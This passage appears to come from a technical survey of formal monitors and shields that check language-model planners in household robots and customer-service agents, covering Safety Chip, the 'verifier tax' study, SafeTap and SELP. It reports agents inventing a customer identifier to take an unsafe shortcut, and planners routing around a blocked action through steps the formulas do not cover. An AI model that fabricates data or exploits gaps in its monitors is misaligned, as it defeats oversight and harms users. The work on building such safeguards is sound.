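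Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart next took up the problem of how to read an unfinished trace, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008). They split the "undecided" verdict in two, and *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes the new verdicts as "presumably true" and "presumably false". Under this scheme, the book errand is presumably false after step 4 and presumably true after step 5. A system could present a "presumably false" verdict to the user as a list of things the robot still has to do. But it shouldn't block an action because of that verdict, since every correct errand that includes a visit to the television passes through the same stage.

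If the planner declares the errand finished after step 4, the remaining formula F `at_tv` becomes *false*, and the monitor can reject the declaration. But a planner that keeps tidying the kitchen indefinitely, without declaring the errand finished, never breaks the television rule. The system therefore needs its own criterion for when an errand is over, such as a time limit, and must treat that moment as the end of the trace.

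The user can also close the loophole with a deadline. "Go to the television within ten steps of shelving the book" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect any violation by the tenth step. However, someone has to choose the limit, and one that is generous in a small flat may be impossible to meet in an office building.

### Formulas that no monitor can decide

Suppose a household robot runs indefinitely and the user wants it to keep returning to its charger, which is written G F `at_charger`. No finite observation can prove that the robot will satisfy or violate this formula, because it could always leave the charger for good or return after a long absence. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must reach its destination and leave it again infinitely often.

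The beginning of a trace is *ugly* for a formula if no finite continuation of it could lead to a definite verdict. Under the usual definition, a formula is monitorable if no beginning is ugly for it, so a verdict always remains possible. F p is monitorable because, however long the robot has gone without p, p could hold at the next step and satisfy the formula. Monitorability doesn't guarantee that a verdict will come, or that both verdicts are possible, since the only verdict a monitor can reach for F p on infinite traces is "satisfied".

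For some formulas, a monitor can lose any chance of reaching a verdict partway through a trace. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses the example X p ∨ G F p, where X p means that p holds at the next step. If p holds at the second step of the trace, the formula is satisfied for good. If it doesn't, only G F p is left, and the monitor will never reach a verdict. The formula is therefore not monitorable under the usual definition, which rules out formulas with an ugly beginning, meaning one after which no verdict is possible. The 2019 paper with the drone counts the same formula as monitorable because its looser definition requires only that at least one trace produce a verdict. Whether a constraint is monitorable can therefore depend on which definition the writer uses.

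Bollig proves that a program can always build a monitor, whether or not the formula is monitorable, but only monitorability guarantees that a verdict always remains possible. A user could install a monitor for the charger rule, see no errors or alarms, and wrongly conclude that the robot is obeying. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, note that people usually discard such formulas for this reason, and work out how a monitor can still partially verify them. In the mixed example above, the second step is still worth monitoring.

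If a trace is finite, the monitor reaches a verdict on every formula by the time the trace ends. The charger rule then concerns only the last step. The monitor can't decide it until then, because the robot can always take another step.

### How large the automaton gets, and what a check costs

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that the Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and that making it deterministic can add a second exponential, so the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi's construction for finite traces has the same bound. Progression helps explain this bound. Each remainder combines the temporal parts of the original formula with "and", "or" and "not", and *n* parts allow 2 to the power of 2ⁿ combinations that differ in meaning, which is 256 for three parts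 and over four billion for five.

Ordinary constraints stay far below this bound. The hallway formula has seven temporal operators, which would allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, but it needs only eight states. A limit of *k* entries needs 2*k* + 2 states. The number of states can grow quickly when a constraint requires the monitor to record exactly when things happened. If the robot must announce every ring of the doorbell exactly ten steps later, the monitor has to record whether the bell rang at each of the last ten steps, which makes 1,024 possibilities. With a delay of twenty steps there are over a million, although the formula is only about twice as long.

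Combining constraints into one automaton multiplies their states. Ten rules like the coffee-machine one, each about different objects, need 30 states as separate automata, three for each rule, but 1,025 as a single automaton. However, separate automata don't reveal conflicts between constraints, such as the one about the television. A reasonable compromise is to combine only constraints that share propositions, since constraints with no proposition in common can't contradict each other unless one of them is impossible to satisfy by itself.

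All of this work happens before the robot moves. During the errand, the monitor looks up one entry in a table at each step and stores the number of the current state, so the time per step and the memory it needs don't grow with the length of the trace. With six propositions there are 64 possible combinations of truth values, so the table for the book errand has 29 × 64 = 1,856 entries. Checking a proposed plan of fifty actions takes fifty lookups, which take negligible time compared with the many seconds a language model may need to write a revision. Deciding whether there is a phone in the gripper also takes far more computing than deciding what follows from it. When the automaton would be too large to build, the monitor can use progression instead, which constructs only the remainders that occur but has to rewrite the formula while the robot works.

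### A second language model as the checker

In Yang and colleagues' Safety Chip, the automaton determines whether an action is allowed, and a language model only puts the reason into words. Having another language model check the plan against the user's sentences would be easier, since nobody would have to translate them into logic, but Yang and colleagues considered language models unreliable at classification. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, a 2026 conference paper on household robots, also uses a deterministic logic program to check plans, as do Lee et al. (2025) for agents that operate phone apps.

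In Nguyen's *VerAct*, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic layer verifies them. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, VerAct succeeded in 80.1% and violated no constraint, while guardrails made of model-generated code reached only 15.4%. When language models verified their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the trouble to temporal confusion and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. The website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper without naming a track, so it may be a workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. The abstract lists medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites, but doesn't mention robots.

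The zero violations are the least surprising of these figures. If the symbolic layer checks every action against the same rules later used to count violations, the count has to be zero. The success rate is more informative, because a system could avoid every violation by refusing to act, and VerAct evidently completed most of its tasks. It still failed in about 5,600 episodes. The abstract doesn't specify whether the 41% fall is relative or in percentage points, or how Nguyen sorted the errors, so we can be less confident about the size of the gap than about its direction.

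The two kinds of error fit what a checker has to track for these constraints. The coffee rule is about order and the hallway rule is about counting, and the automaton's current state records both. A language model has to reconstruct them from the text of the history for each check.

Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but it isn't clear how quickly. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examined 15 models in three domains and found that the link between a model's capability and its performance as a verifier depends on the problem's difficulty, so a stronger checker won't help equally everywhere. The checker may also not be independent of the planner. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which tested agents that use software tools, used a single model as planner, actor and verifier, with a different prompt for each role. A model that misreads a rule when planning may well misread it again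 when verifying. It may also accept a plan just because the plan says it will leave the phone alone.

The case for using a language model as the checker is that many wishes have no formula, and for those the alternative to a fallible check is no check at all. "Don't make a mess" can't be written with the six propositions of the book errand, and it is hard to say which propositions would be enough. The agents in *The Verifier Tax* work under policies written in ordinary prose, and one version of the verifier also receives the safety rules in prose. AdaPlanBench also had to use a language model as judge because its simulated users objected to things like running water over a lid.

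That judge disagreed with human annotators on only about one turn in ten, but if these errors were independent, it would get every turn of an average run right only about 55% of the time. Evidence from robot planning is also limited. Dantas and colleagues reviewed a study of language models as verifiers of household plans and rated it as having a high risk of bias.

The two kinds of checker can work together. *VReAct* (2026) runs a deterministic test at each stage of an agent's work, optionally followed by a language-model judge. In a pilot study of 47 runs on ten questions, the deterministic tests produced eight of the nine corrections and added no cost. Nine corrections are too few to generalise from, and the agents answered questions rather than moving objects, but running the deterministic test first makes sense for robots too. The automaton can check the constraints involving the phone,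 the coffee machine, the television and the hallway, while the language model judges whether the robot is making a mess.

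## Blocking an action and asking the planner for another

When a monitor rejects an action, the simplest response is re-prompting, in which the system returns the action to the planner with the reason for the rejection and asks for another. Yang and colleagues at Brown University built their Safety Chip around this loop in 2023 and presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024.

### The re-prompting loop

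The planner in Safety Chip proposes one action at a time, and every proposal goes through the same steps:

1. The system predicts how the action would change the propositions and moves the automaton accordingly.
2. If the new state has no path to an accepting state, the monitor rejects the action before the robot carries it out.
3. A language model receives the constraints in English, the actions accepted so far, the rejected action and the truth values that go with each of them. It writes a short explanation of the violation.
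4. The system adds the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner chooses again.

Rejecting the action would be enough to keep the robot from breaking the rule. But without an added explanation, the planner would get the same prompt as before and would probably propose the same action again or a similar one. Since the automaton alone decides what is allowed, a bad explanation can waste an attempt but can't let a forbidden action through.

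### The book errand with ten constraints

Yang and colleagues published a full record of the book errand, which had six constraints besides the four in the running example. The robot may not go to the bedside table before the bookshelf, and it may never put the book in the mailbox. Once it has been in the hallway, it must later visit both the statue and the television. After passing the lamp, it must visit the television, and after shelving the book, it must put the mail on the office table. The planner started without any of this information.

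| Actions the monitor accepted | Action it then rejected | Reason in the error message |
|---|---|---|
| none | walk to the bedside table | the robot has not been to the bookshelf |
| walk to the bookshelf, walk to the bedside table, find the book | pick up the book | the coffee machine is not on |
| walk to the coffee machine, touch it, return to the bedside table, pick up the book, walk to the bookshelf, put the book there | declare the errand finished | the robot has not visited the television or put the mail on the office table |
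| fetch the mail, put it on the office table, walk to the television, walk to the starting point | declare the errand finished | the robot has not visited the statue |
| walk to the statue, declare the errand finished | none | |

The planner tried to stop twice while obligations were outstanding. By the first attempt, the robot already had to visit the statue, because its walk from the bookshelf to the bedside table had taken it past the lamp and through the hallway. No step of the plan mentions either place, but the monitor tracks the propositions during an action as well as after it. The first explanation omitted the statue, so the planner received that requirement only after a second rejection.

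It is odd that the monitor accepted an ending with the robot at the statue. As the first section explained, Yang and colleagues' formula for the television rule requires the robot to be at the television if the trace ends with the book on the shelf. The system may have treated placing the book as a single event, which would match the English rule better than the printed formula does.

The record also shows a weakness of blocking one action at a time. The planner is told about a constraint only when it is about to break it. The robot was already standing beside the book when the planner was told about the coffee machine. Suppose the machine had been on the bookshelf's side of the hallway and the hallway were the only way across. The robot would have crossed once to reach the book, again to switch on the machine and a third time to return. It would then have been holding the book with no permitted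 way back to the shelf. A planner given the coffee rule from the start would have needed only two crossings.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with GPT-4 as the planner. Each task had five constraints, and they applied one to five of them at a time. One set of experiments, Four Room, constrained only visits to rooms, such as entering the bathroom before the kitchen. The other, Mobile Manipulation, added constraints on objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. A run was successful if it ended in the goal state, and safe if it broke no constraint on the way.

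| Planner | Four Room: success (%) | Four Room: safety (%) | Mobile Manipulation: success (%) | Mobile Manipulation: safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the constraints | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Constraints in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100 | 54 | 96 | 62 |
| Safety Chip, unverified formulas | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, expert-verified formulas | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

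The two safety scores of 100% are the least informative results about the method. The simulator supplied the truth values, and the automaton that blocked the actions also defined what counted as a violation, so any other score would have pointed to a fault in the software. The success rate of 98% is more informative because it could have been much lower. GPT-4 nearly always found another way to finish the task after a rejection.

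GPT-4 kept to all the constraints in only 56% of runs when they were in its prompt, and in 38% and 30% when they were not. The safety rate hardly changed when experts reworded the constraints to match the verified formulas, so vague English doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Safety Chip did worse on both measures when nobody had checked its formulas, since a mistranslated formula can permit what the user forbade or forbid a step the task needs.

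All the rates are even numbers, which would fit fifty runs per cell, or ten tasks at each of five constraint counts. If so, the 44-point gap between prompting and the verified Safety Chip would be 22 runs, too many to put down to chance, while a two-point difference would be a single run. The size of the gap is specific to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer planners probably follow constraints in their prompts more reliably.

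The tasks were also easier than most requests a household robot would get. Each prompt included a worked example with the exact sequence of actions that would achieve the goal, and every task was possible under its constraints. The planner only had to adapt a known solution, so the 98% doesn't measure how often it would recover from a rejection on an unfamiliar task.

Yang and colleagues then tested Safety Chip on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. They used two tasks with up to ten constraints each and ran each task twice. Safety Chip was safe in 100% of runs and successful in 98%. Prompting had the same success rate but was safe in only 34%. Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program to control the robot, was safe in 55% of runs and successful in 53%.

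The two alternatives, prompting and Code as Policies, became less safe as the number of constraints grew. Prompting fell from 75% safe with fewer than five constraints to 0% with more than five, and Code as Policies fell from 70% to 40%. The comparison with Code as Policies is somewhat unfair because it generated its program in a single attempt, without feedback from error messages.

The robot test provides limited evidence. It covered only two tasks, and the second run of each probably almost repeated the first because the researchers had set the language model to minimise randomness. They also assumed that the verified formulas were correct and that there would be no mechanical failures. But the test does support the narrower claim that a planner that fails to track ten constraints by itself can satisfy them when a monitor reports each mistake.

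Finally, the researchers ran three tests in which the constraints contradicted the task. The two alternatives attempted the task anyway and broke the constraints, while Safety Chip stopped without entering an unsafe state. Stopping is the right result, but an automaton built from the constraints can't always detect such a conflict by itself. If the user asks the robot to shelve a book but forbids it to pick the book up, the robot can satisfy the constraint by doing nothing. Because the automaton doesn't include the goal, it rejects each attempt to pick up the book but doesn't detect that the task is impossible. Something else, such as a retry limit, has to end the attempts.

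### Safe success rate

Yang and colleagues report success and safety separately, so a reader can't always tell how many runs were both. The safe success rate counts them together. Dantas and colleagues define it, for a set of tasks and a formula φ, as

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly by a plan that satisfies φ) ÷ (all tasks).

A robot that never leaves its charger may have a perfect safety rate, but its safe success rate is zero. The safe success rate is suitable only for tasks that can be completed under their constraints. In the three contradictory tests, Safety Chip correctly gave up, but it would still have scored zero on this measure.

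If the success rate is *s* per cent and the safety rate is *f* per cent, the safe success rate is at most the smaller of the two and at least *s* + *f* − 100, or zero if that is negative. It must therefore be 98% for Safety Chip with verified formulas and 56% for prompting in both VirtualHome sets. For Safety Chip with unverified formulas in Four Room, it is between 60% and 76%. For Code as Policies on the Spot robot, it is between 8% and 53%, a range too wide to be very useful.

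Research on household robots has started to report the combined measure directly. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it in 161 simulated scenarios where a planner has to notice hazards and deal with them at the right time, for example by wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same measure to a selection of those scenarios.

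IS-Bench had no monitor to block actions, but it shows why the combined measure matters, because fewer violations didn't necessarily mean more tasks finished safely. Lu and colleagues compared a general reminder about safety with an instruction to identify the risks first and then plan around them. With the instruction, the planner Qwen2.5-VL-72B met 67.9% of the safety conditions that its actions triggered, up from 42.0% with the reminder. But it completed fewer tasks (49.1%, down from 66.5%), so its safe success rate rose only from 27.3% to 29.8%. A smaller planner, InternVL3-8B, also met more of the conditions, but its safe success rate fell from 19.9% to 10.6%.

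### The "verifier tax"

The main objection to blocking is that it doesn't ensure that the task is completed safely. The most often cited evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax*, a study of agents that carry out transactions for airline and retail customers, not robots. According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, blocking stopped 94% of unsafe actions in the study, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

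The agents worked in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation with a database, a simulated customer and written policies, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. The researchers compared an agent that acted directly with two setups in which a verifier reviewed each action first, one of which also gave the verifier the policy rules. They tested two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, both small by current standards. Each model ran 165 tasks three times in each of the three setups, for 2,970 runs in total.

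Without a verifier, the safe success rate was already close to zero, between 0% and 2.6%. With one, it ranged from 0% to 5.3%, and in every comparison it was the same or slightly higher. Dantas and colleagues list the finding in their table of evidence as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (their abbreviation for safe success rate), which these results don't support.

The 94% figure applies to GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, where 93.7% of the runs contained an identifier that the agent had made up. In one run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with an invented postcode. At least 280 of the 345 runs in each retail arrangement with a verifier must have contained such a violation. If the verifier had stopped 94% of them, it would have issued more than 4,000 rejections in one arrangement alone, but the whole study recorded only 2,414 separate sequences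 of rejections, over 95% of which consisted of a single rejection. The two percentages therefore can't refer to the same violations. One likely reason is that the verifier's instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, so it would probably have approved a lookup like the "John Doe" one.

Dantas and colleagues describe agents that invent identifiers because the verifier has blocked the proper route. However, the "John Doe" run had no verifier, so blocking can't have caused the agent's behavior there. The study gives good evidence that agents take unsafe shortcuts, but weaker evidence that being blocked causes them to.

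The researchers also argue that agents can't recover from a rejection. Runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs without any rejection or error. (Both figures include unsafe successes.) The agents therefore failed at most tasks with or without a rejection. Dantas and colleagues suggest why agents might fail to recover. Refusals may be rare in a model's training data, so a refusal could put the model in an unfamiliar situation where its mistakes compound, with the total growing as the square of the number of steps. They note that none of the studies they reviewed has tested this hypothesis, and the gap of 2.6 percentage points gives it little support.

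The survey rates the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as "Very Low", calls for independent replication and warns against applying the exact figures outside τ-bench. It cites two other benchmarks as showing a similar pattern. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers web, phone and robot agents, the best agent completed 35.19% of tasks without a safety violation, but the survey notes that no mechanism blocked its actions. On *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robot planners, Dantas and colleagues report that an agent designed with safety in mind substantially narrowed the gap, which suggests that the problem isn't inherent in all such systems.

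Safety Chip's 98% and the verifier's 5% come from tests that differed in nearly every way, so they don't contradict each other. Safety Chip had a stronger planner, a worked solution in every prompt, exact truth values and an automaton as the checker. The verifier was the same small language model as the agent it was checking. Neither result shows how often a good planner with a formal monitor would finish an unfamiliar household task safely. Both indicate that the monitor can rule out a bad action, but finishing the task safely still depends on the planner finding a good one.

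### Detours, endless retries and abandoned errands

After a rejection, a planner that can't find a good action may propose another unsafe one. A formal monitor checks each new proposal against every formula, so it catches actions that break a different constraint, but it misses unsafe actions for which there is no proposition. Suppose the phone is lying on the book and the monitor blocks the robot from picking up the phone. The planner may then propose tilting the book until the phone slides off. `holds_phone` stays false throughout, so the monitor allows the action. The rejection could make things worse here, because it steers the planner away from an action that the formulas cover and towards one that they don't.

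The planner may also keep proposing the same blocked action. This was rare in the customer-service study, where only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached three rejections in a row. In each of those runs, all three rejections had the same reason, and only one run succeeded, so more attempts would probably not have helped. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a robot controller that checks each movement for obstacles, asks the language model again if the check fails, and stops asking after a set number of failures.

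The system's behavior at that limit matters more than where the limit is set. The customer-service agents were allowed to carry out the third rejected action so that the run could continue. A robot with the same arrangement would pick up the phone if its planner proposed doing so often enough. To enforce the constraint, the system must reject every proposal that violates it, including the last, and abandon the errand if no permitted action is available.

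Retries also take time and computation. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without one, but much of the increase came from the extra model calls for planning and verification at every turn. A formal monitor replaces the verification call with a table lookup, so it needs a language model only to explain a rejection and propose another action.

A monitor can always protect a safety property by halting the robot before the violation, since a stopped robot can't pick up the phone or enter the hallway a fourth time. But abandoning the errand can violate an obligation to do something eventually. If the robot has opened the fridge and must close it later, stopping leaves it open permanently, which violates the constraint. The monitor can refuse to let the planner declare the errand finished, but that doesn't help if the planner has no acceptable action left to propose.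 The robot then needs an action that leads towards meeting the obligation, and some shields can supply one without the planner.

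## Shields that restrict or replace the plan

A monitor can approve every action and still let the robot reach a point where it can no longer keep the rules. Suppose a robot may enter the hallway of a flat at most three times, and must visit the television after putting the book on the bookshelf. The book, the mail and the television are on the west side, the bookshelf is on the east side, and the hallway is the only way across. The robot carries the book east, goes back for the mail with the book still in its gripper, and crosses east again. It has now entered the hallway three times without breaking a rule. If it then puts the book on the shelf, it will have to enter the hallway a fourth time to reach the television.

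The monitor allows the shelving because its formulas contain no floor plan. It first rejects an action when the robot tries to enter the hallway again, and by then no action can satisfy both rules. A shield can prevent this by combining the automaton with a model of the flat and blocking the shelving.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. The shield therefore has to compute in advance which states leave the robot a way to comply with its constraints.

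### Computing the states that are still safe

Each state of the shield pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the world model, such as the robot's position and whether it is holding the book. The computation treats the errand as a game between the robot and its environment, meaning everything the robot doesn't control. At each step the environment moves first, for example by closing a door, and then the robot chooses an action. The robot wins if the game never reaches a state that violates a rule.

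For safety properties, a program finds the states from which the robot can always win by removing all the others:

1. Let S₀ contain every state that doesn't violate a rule.
2. Keep a state in the next set only if, for every move the environment could make, the robot has some action that leads to a state in the current set. In symbols, Sᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Sᵢ : for every e there is an a with next(s, e, a) ∈ Sᵢ}.
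3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

The process ends because there are finitely many states and every round but the last removes at least one. The remaining set is the winning region. While the robot works, the shield permits only actions that lead to another state in the winning region, and at least one such action always exists.

The television rule is an eventual obligation, so it needs a deadline before this computation can apply. Suppose the robot must reach the television within four steps of shelving the book, and consider the states in which it is on the east side, has used three hallway entries and has yet to make the visit. The first round removes the state with one step left, since waiting misses the deadline and entering the hallway breaks the limit. The second round removes the state with two steps left, because waiting leads to the state just removed. By the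 end of the fourth round, the state in which the robot has just shelved the book has also been removed. The fifth round removes nothing, because a robot that hasn't shelved the book can always keep holding it. The shield therefore blocks one action in that position, shelving the book.

That keeps the robot within the constraints, but the book is not delivered. To ensure both, the formula must also include the goal that the book ends up on the shelf. The shield would then intervene earlier and stop the robot from leaving the hallway on the west side when it went back for the mail, because from there it would need its third entry to reach the shelf and a fourth to reach the television.

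The result also depends on what the environment can do in the model. If another person can shut the hallway door for as long as they like, the robot might miss the deadline however few entries it has used, so the shield would forbid shelving the book even on the first trip. If the modeled door never stays shut for more than one step at a time, the robot needs at most three steps to reach the television, and the shield allows shelving as long as the robot has an entry left. But the guarantee holds only while the real door also never stays shut for longer than that. Alshiekh and colleagues accept a coarse model of the environment, provided it covers everything the real environment might do.

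What a shield can guarantee also depends on whether the robot sees the environment's move before choosing its own. Suppose the robot must never be in the hallway at the same time as a child. If it learns where the child is before it acts, it can enter an empty hallway and leave when the child comes in. If it has to commit to its action first, the child might step in at the same moment, so the only safe choice is to stay out. The second step of the computation would then require one action that works for every move of the environment, which is a stricter condition. If a shield is computed on the assumption that the robot can always react in time, its guarantee may therefore not hold. Alshiekh and colleagues allow for this by letting part of the environment's input arrive too late to affect the action.

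For an obligation without a deadline, the computation starts with the set of states in which the robot may stop. It then adds every state from which the robot can move into the set whatever the environment does, and repeats this until no states are left to add. The round in which a state is added gives an upper limit on the number of steps the robot still needs. If the planner keeps proposing forbidden actions or does nothing useful, the shield can take over and choose actions that reduce this limit. The robot that has opened the fridge can then close it without the planner, as long as its world model includes an action for closing the fridge.

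Some rules are impossible to enforce against every move the environment could make. The winning region is then empty, and Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) note in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* that no shield exists. The user can learn this before the robot sets off, whereas a monitor for the same rules would start running without reporting a problem.

### Changing as little as possible

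Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the method in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware that is too complex to verify in full. The design and shield together must always obey the chosen properties, and the shield must change the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible. The limit on changes protects useful behaviour that nobody has written down as a formula.

One example is a controller for traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. If it turns both lights green, the shield has to change at least one of them to red, but it can't determine which road was meant to have the green light. It therefore keeps track of every permitted output that might have been intended and narrows these down as later outputs arrive. The shield may depart from the controller's output for at most *k* steps in a row after a violation. If a second violation occurs during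 those steps, the shield enforces the rules without also keeping its output close to the controller's.

A robot's shield can determine from its rules that picking up the phone is forbidden, but not what the planner would have chosen instead. Waiting, walking to the coffee machine and picking up the book may all be permitted, but only one helps with the errand. Replacing even one action can therefore change the plan substantially.

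Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error, placing the shield either before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions, so the choice among them stays with the agent, which has more information about the task than the shield does. A shield placed after the agent replaces only the agent's unsafe choices. This requires no change to the agent, but the shield has to supply the replacement itself.

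How the shield stores its strategy also affects how often it intervenes. Rodríguez and colleagues compare a shield built from the whole winning region with one built from a single controller, which is one way of winning. The single-controller shield can reject a safe action just because its controller would have chosen a different one. For example, if the controller goes to the coffee machine first, the shield might stop the robot from collecting the mail first, even though no rule forbids it.

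### Four designs for language models

Four recent systems apply these ideas to language models. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026 conference paper) corrects the commands of a simulated four-legged robot. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, ICRA 2025) prevents a planner from writing forbidden steps into its plan. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does much the same for customer-service agents. The fourth is RoboGuard, which the first section introduced.

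| System | What goes in | What comes out | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTap | sensor readings and one proposed command at each step | the same command or a corrected one | the commands satisfy the formula for any sensor readings the model allows |
| SELP | a formula for the whole request, the plan so far and the planner's probabilities for the next step | a next step after which the formula can still come true | a finished plan satisfies the formula |
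| Agent-C | formal policies, the record of past calls, data from the tools and a proposed call | a compliant call or an error message | no call that the agent carries out breaks a policy |
| RoboGuard | general safety rules, a map and a complete plan | the whole plan or the safety formula alone | whatever comes out complies with the safety formula |

Only SafeTap solves the game against the environment in advance. SELP looks ahead through the automaton, but it has no model of the flat, so it can't detect the hallway trap. RoboGuard would reject a complete plan that included a fourth hallway entry or ended without the television visit, if the predicted trace showed either violation. But rejecting revised plans wouldn't get the robot out if it were already in the trap.

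### SafeTap: correcting a walking robot

In SafeTap, a person or a language model gives an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left". A separate language model translates it into a string of 17 bits that sets the pattern of foot contacts, the gait, a speed from 0 to 15, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any outside disturbance. At every step, the shield reads both strings and either passes the command on or replaces it.

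Some rules are immediate, such as a maximum speed of 3 on slippery ground. Others apply over time, such as returning to a walk after a disturbance. The model also assumes limits on the environment, such as the slope changing by at most two units per step, so the shield can prepare for a steeper slope without allowing for a cliff at every step.

Rodríguez and Sánchez could have used the same method to build a complete controller with no language model. They decided against it because such a controller would be too cautious, rely on a drastically simplified model of the world, or be too large to compute. Aims such as finishing the task efficiently are also hard to express as temporal constraints. The shield has to model only what its rules depend on and leaves the rest to the planner.

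The experiments tested four versions of the robot in 120 runs of 1,000 steps each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model. Without the shield, the robots committed 495 violations when a person gave the instructions, 560 when a language model did, and 356 when the language model received explanations of its mistakes. With the shield, they committed none in any condition. The unshielded robots averaged about one violation per run, so even a planner that chooses a safe command nearly every time can break a rule within twenty seconds of simulated walking.

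The zeros follow from the design, as Safety Chip's perfect safety scores do, so the shield's running time is more informative. The shield took an average of 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The language model's reported average was 3.58 milliseconds, which is far too fast for a request to a hosted model, so each request's time was probably averaged over the many steps that followed the same instruction.

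The robots also slowed down, from an average speed of 10.95 to 7.08 in 160 runs with odd or vague instructions, such as a request to show how nervous the robot was. The rules are meant to cause some of this slowdown, but the shield may also have intervened more than it needed to. Its reported intervention rate was 7.05%, while the unshielded robots committed 123 violations in 160,000 steps, or about 0.08%. If both figures count steps, the shield changed about ninety commands for every violation that occurred without it. SafeTap takes its corrections from a single controller, the design that Rodríguez and colleagues found too intrusive in 2024.

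A second result in the paper makes that reading doubtful. In longer runs with a language model as planner, the shield averaged 5.2 corrections per 10,000 steps, or about 0.05%. Rodríguez and Sánchez write that odd instructions raised the intervention rate only slightly, so the two figures probably use different units. The experiment shows that the shield is fast, but not how much of the planner's intended behaviour it leaves unchanged.

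Explanations also helped the planner, cutting the average number of repeated unsafe proposals from 42 to 17. This supports combining a shield with feedback, since fewer corrections leave more of the planner's own choices in place. All the tests were in simulation, and Rodríguez and Sánchez say that a physical robot would add sensor noise and forces that their model simplifies. Their rules govern how the robot walks, so the shield would also need a model of the building to enforce a user's rule about the hallway.

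### SELP: ruling out steps as the planner writes

A language model writes a plan piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. SELP uses constrained decoding, which changes those probabilities. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B, and the planner is about to complete the step "go to". It gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. If the planner picks A, SELP moves the automaton forward and finds no path to an accepting state. It then sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others, to 0.76 for B and 0.16 for D, and the planner chooses again.

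The planner can't choose the rejected action again at that step, as it could with re-prompting. However, the system needs the model's probabilities, and Kamath and colleagues note that commercial providers don't fully disclose them. Wu and colleagues used Llama2-7b, an open model.

SELP's automaton covers the goal as well as the constraints, so it can detect some dead ends without a map. In one task, the drone had to visit several rooms, including the blue, black and orange ones, but could never enter the black or orange room after the blue one. Visiting the blue room first would break no rule, but it would make the task impossible to finish. SELP therefore rules out the blue room until the drone has visited the black and orange rooms. The hallway trap is different because it comes from the layout of the flat rather than the formula.

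The tests used 500 drone tasks in simulated buildings with twelve rooms and 500 table-top tasks in which a robot arm moved coloured blocks from racks into boxes. Each task had one to five constraints. Wu and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of plans that satisfy the whole task specification, including the goal, so it corresponds to the safe success rate.

| Planner | Drone: safety (%) | Drone: planning time (s) | Table-top: safety (%) | Table-top: planning time (s) |
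|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 5.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | 37.6 | 2.2 | 30.8 | 4.1 |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4 | 28.1 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6 | 140.7 | 74.0 | 138.5 |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8 | 2.9 | 69.6 | 3.5 |
| SELP without training on example plans | 77.8 | 10.1 | 81.4 | 11.9 |
| SELP | 95.2 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 7.6 |

The full SELP system beat Safety Chip by 10.8 percentage points on the drone tasks and 20.4 on the table-top robot-arm tasks, and planned several times faster. But SELP's planner had trained on tens of thousands of example plans for each kind of task, while Safety Chip used GPT-4 without such training. Without that training, SELP did worse than Safety Chip on the drone tasks and better on the robot-arm tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that constrained decoding is always safer than re-prompting.

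The fifth and last rows give the clearest evidence for constrained decoding. Adding it to the trained planner raised safety by 14.4 points for the drone and 24 for the arm. The safe drone plans took only about 7.6% longer to carry out. With constrained decoding, a small and now outdated model also did far better than GPT-4 did without a check, so a weak planner can benefit greatly if the constraints are available as formulas.

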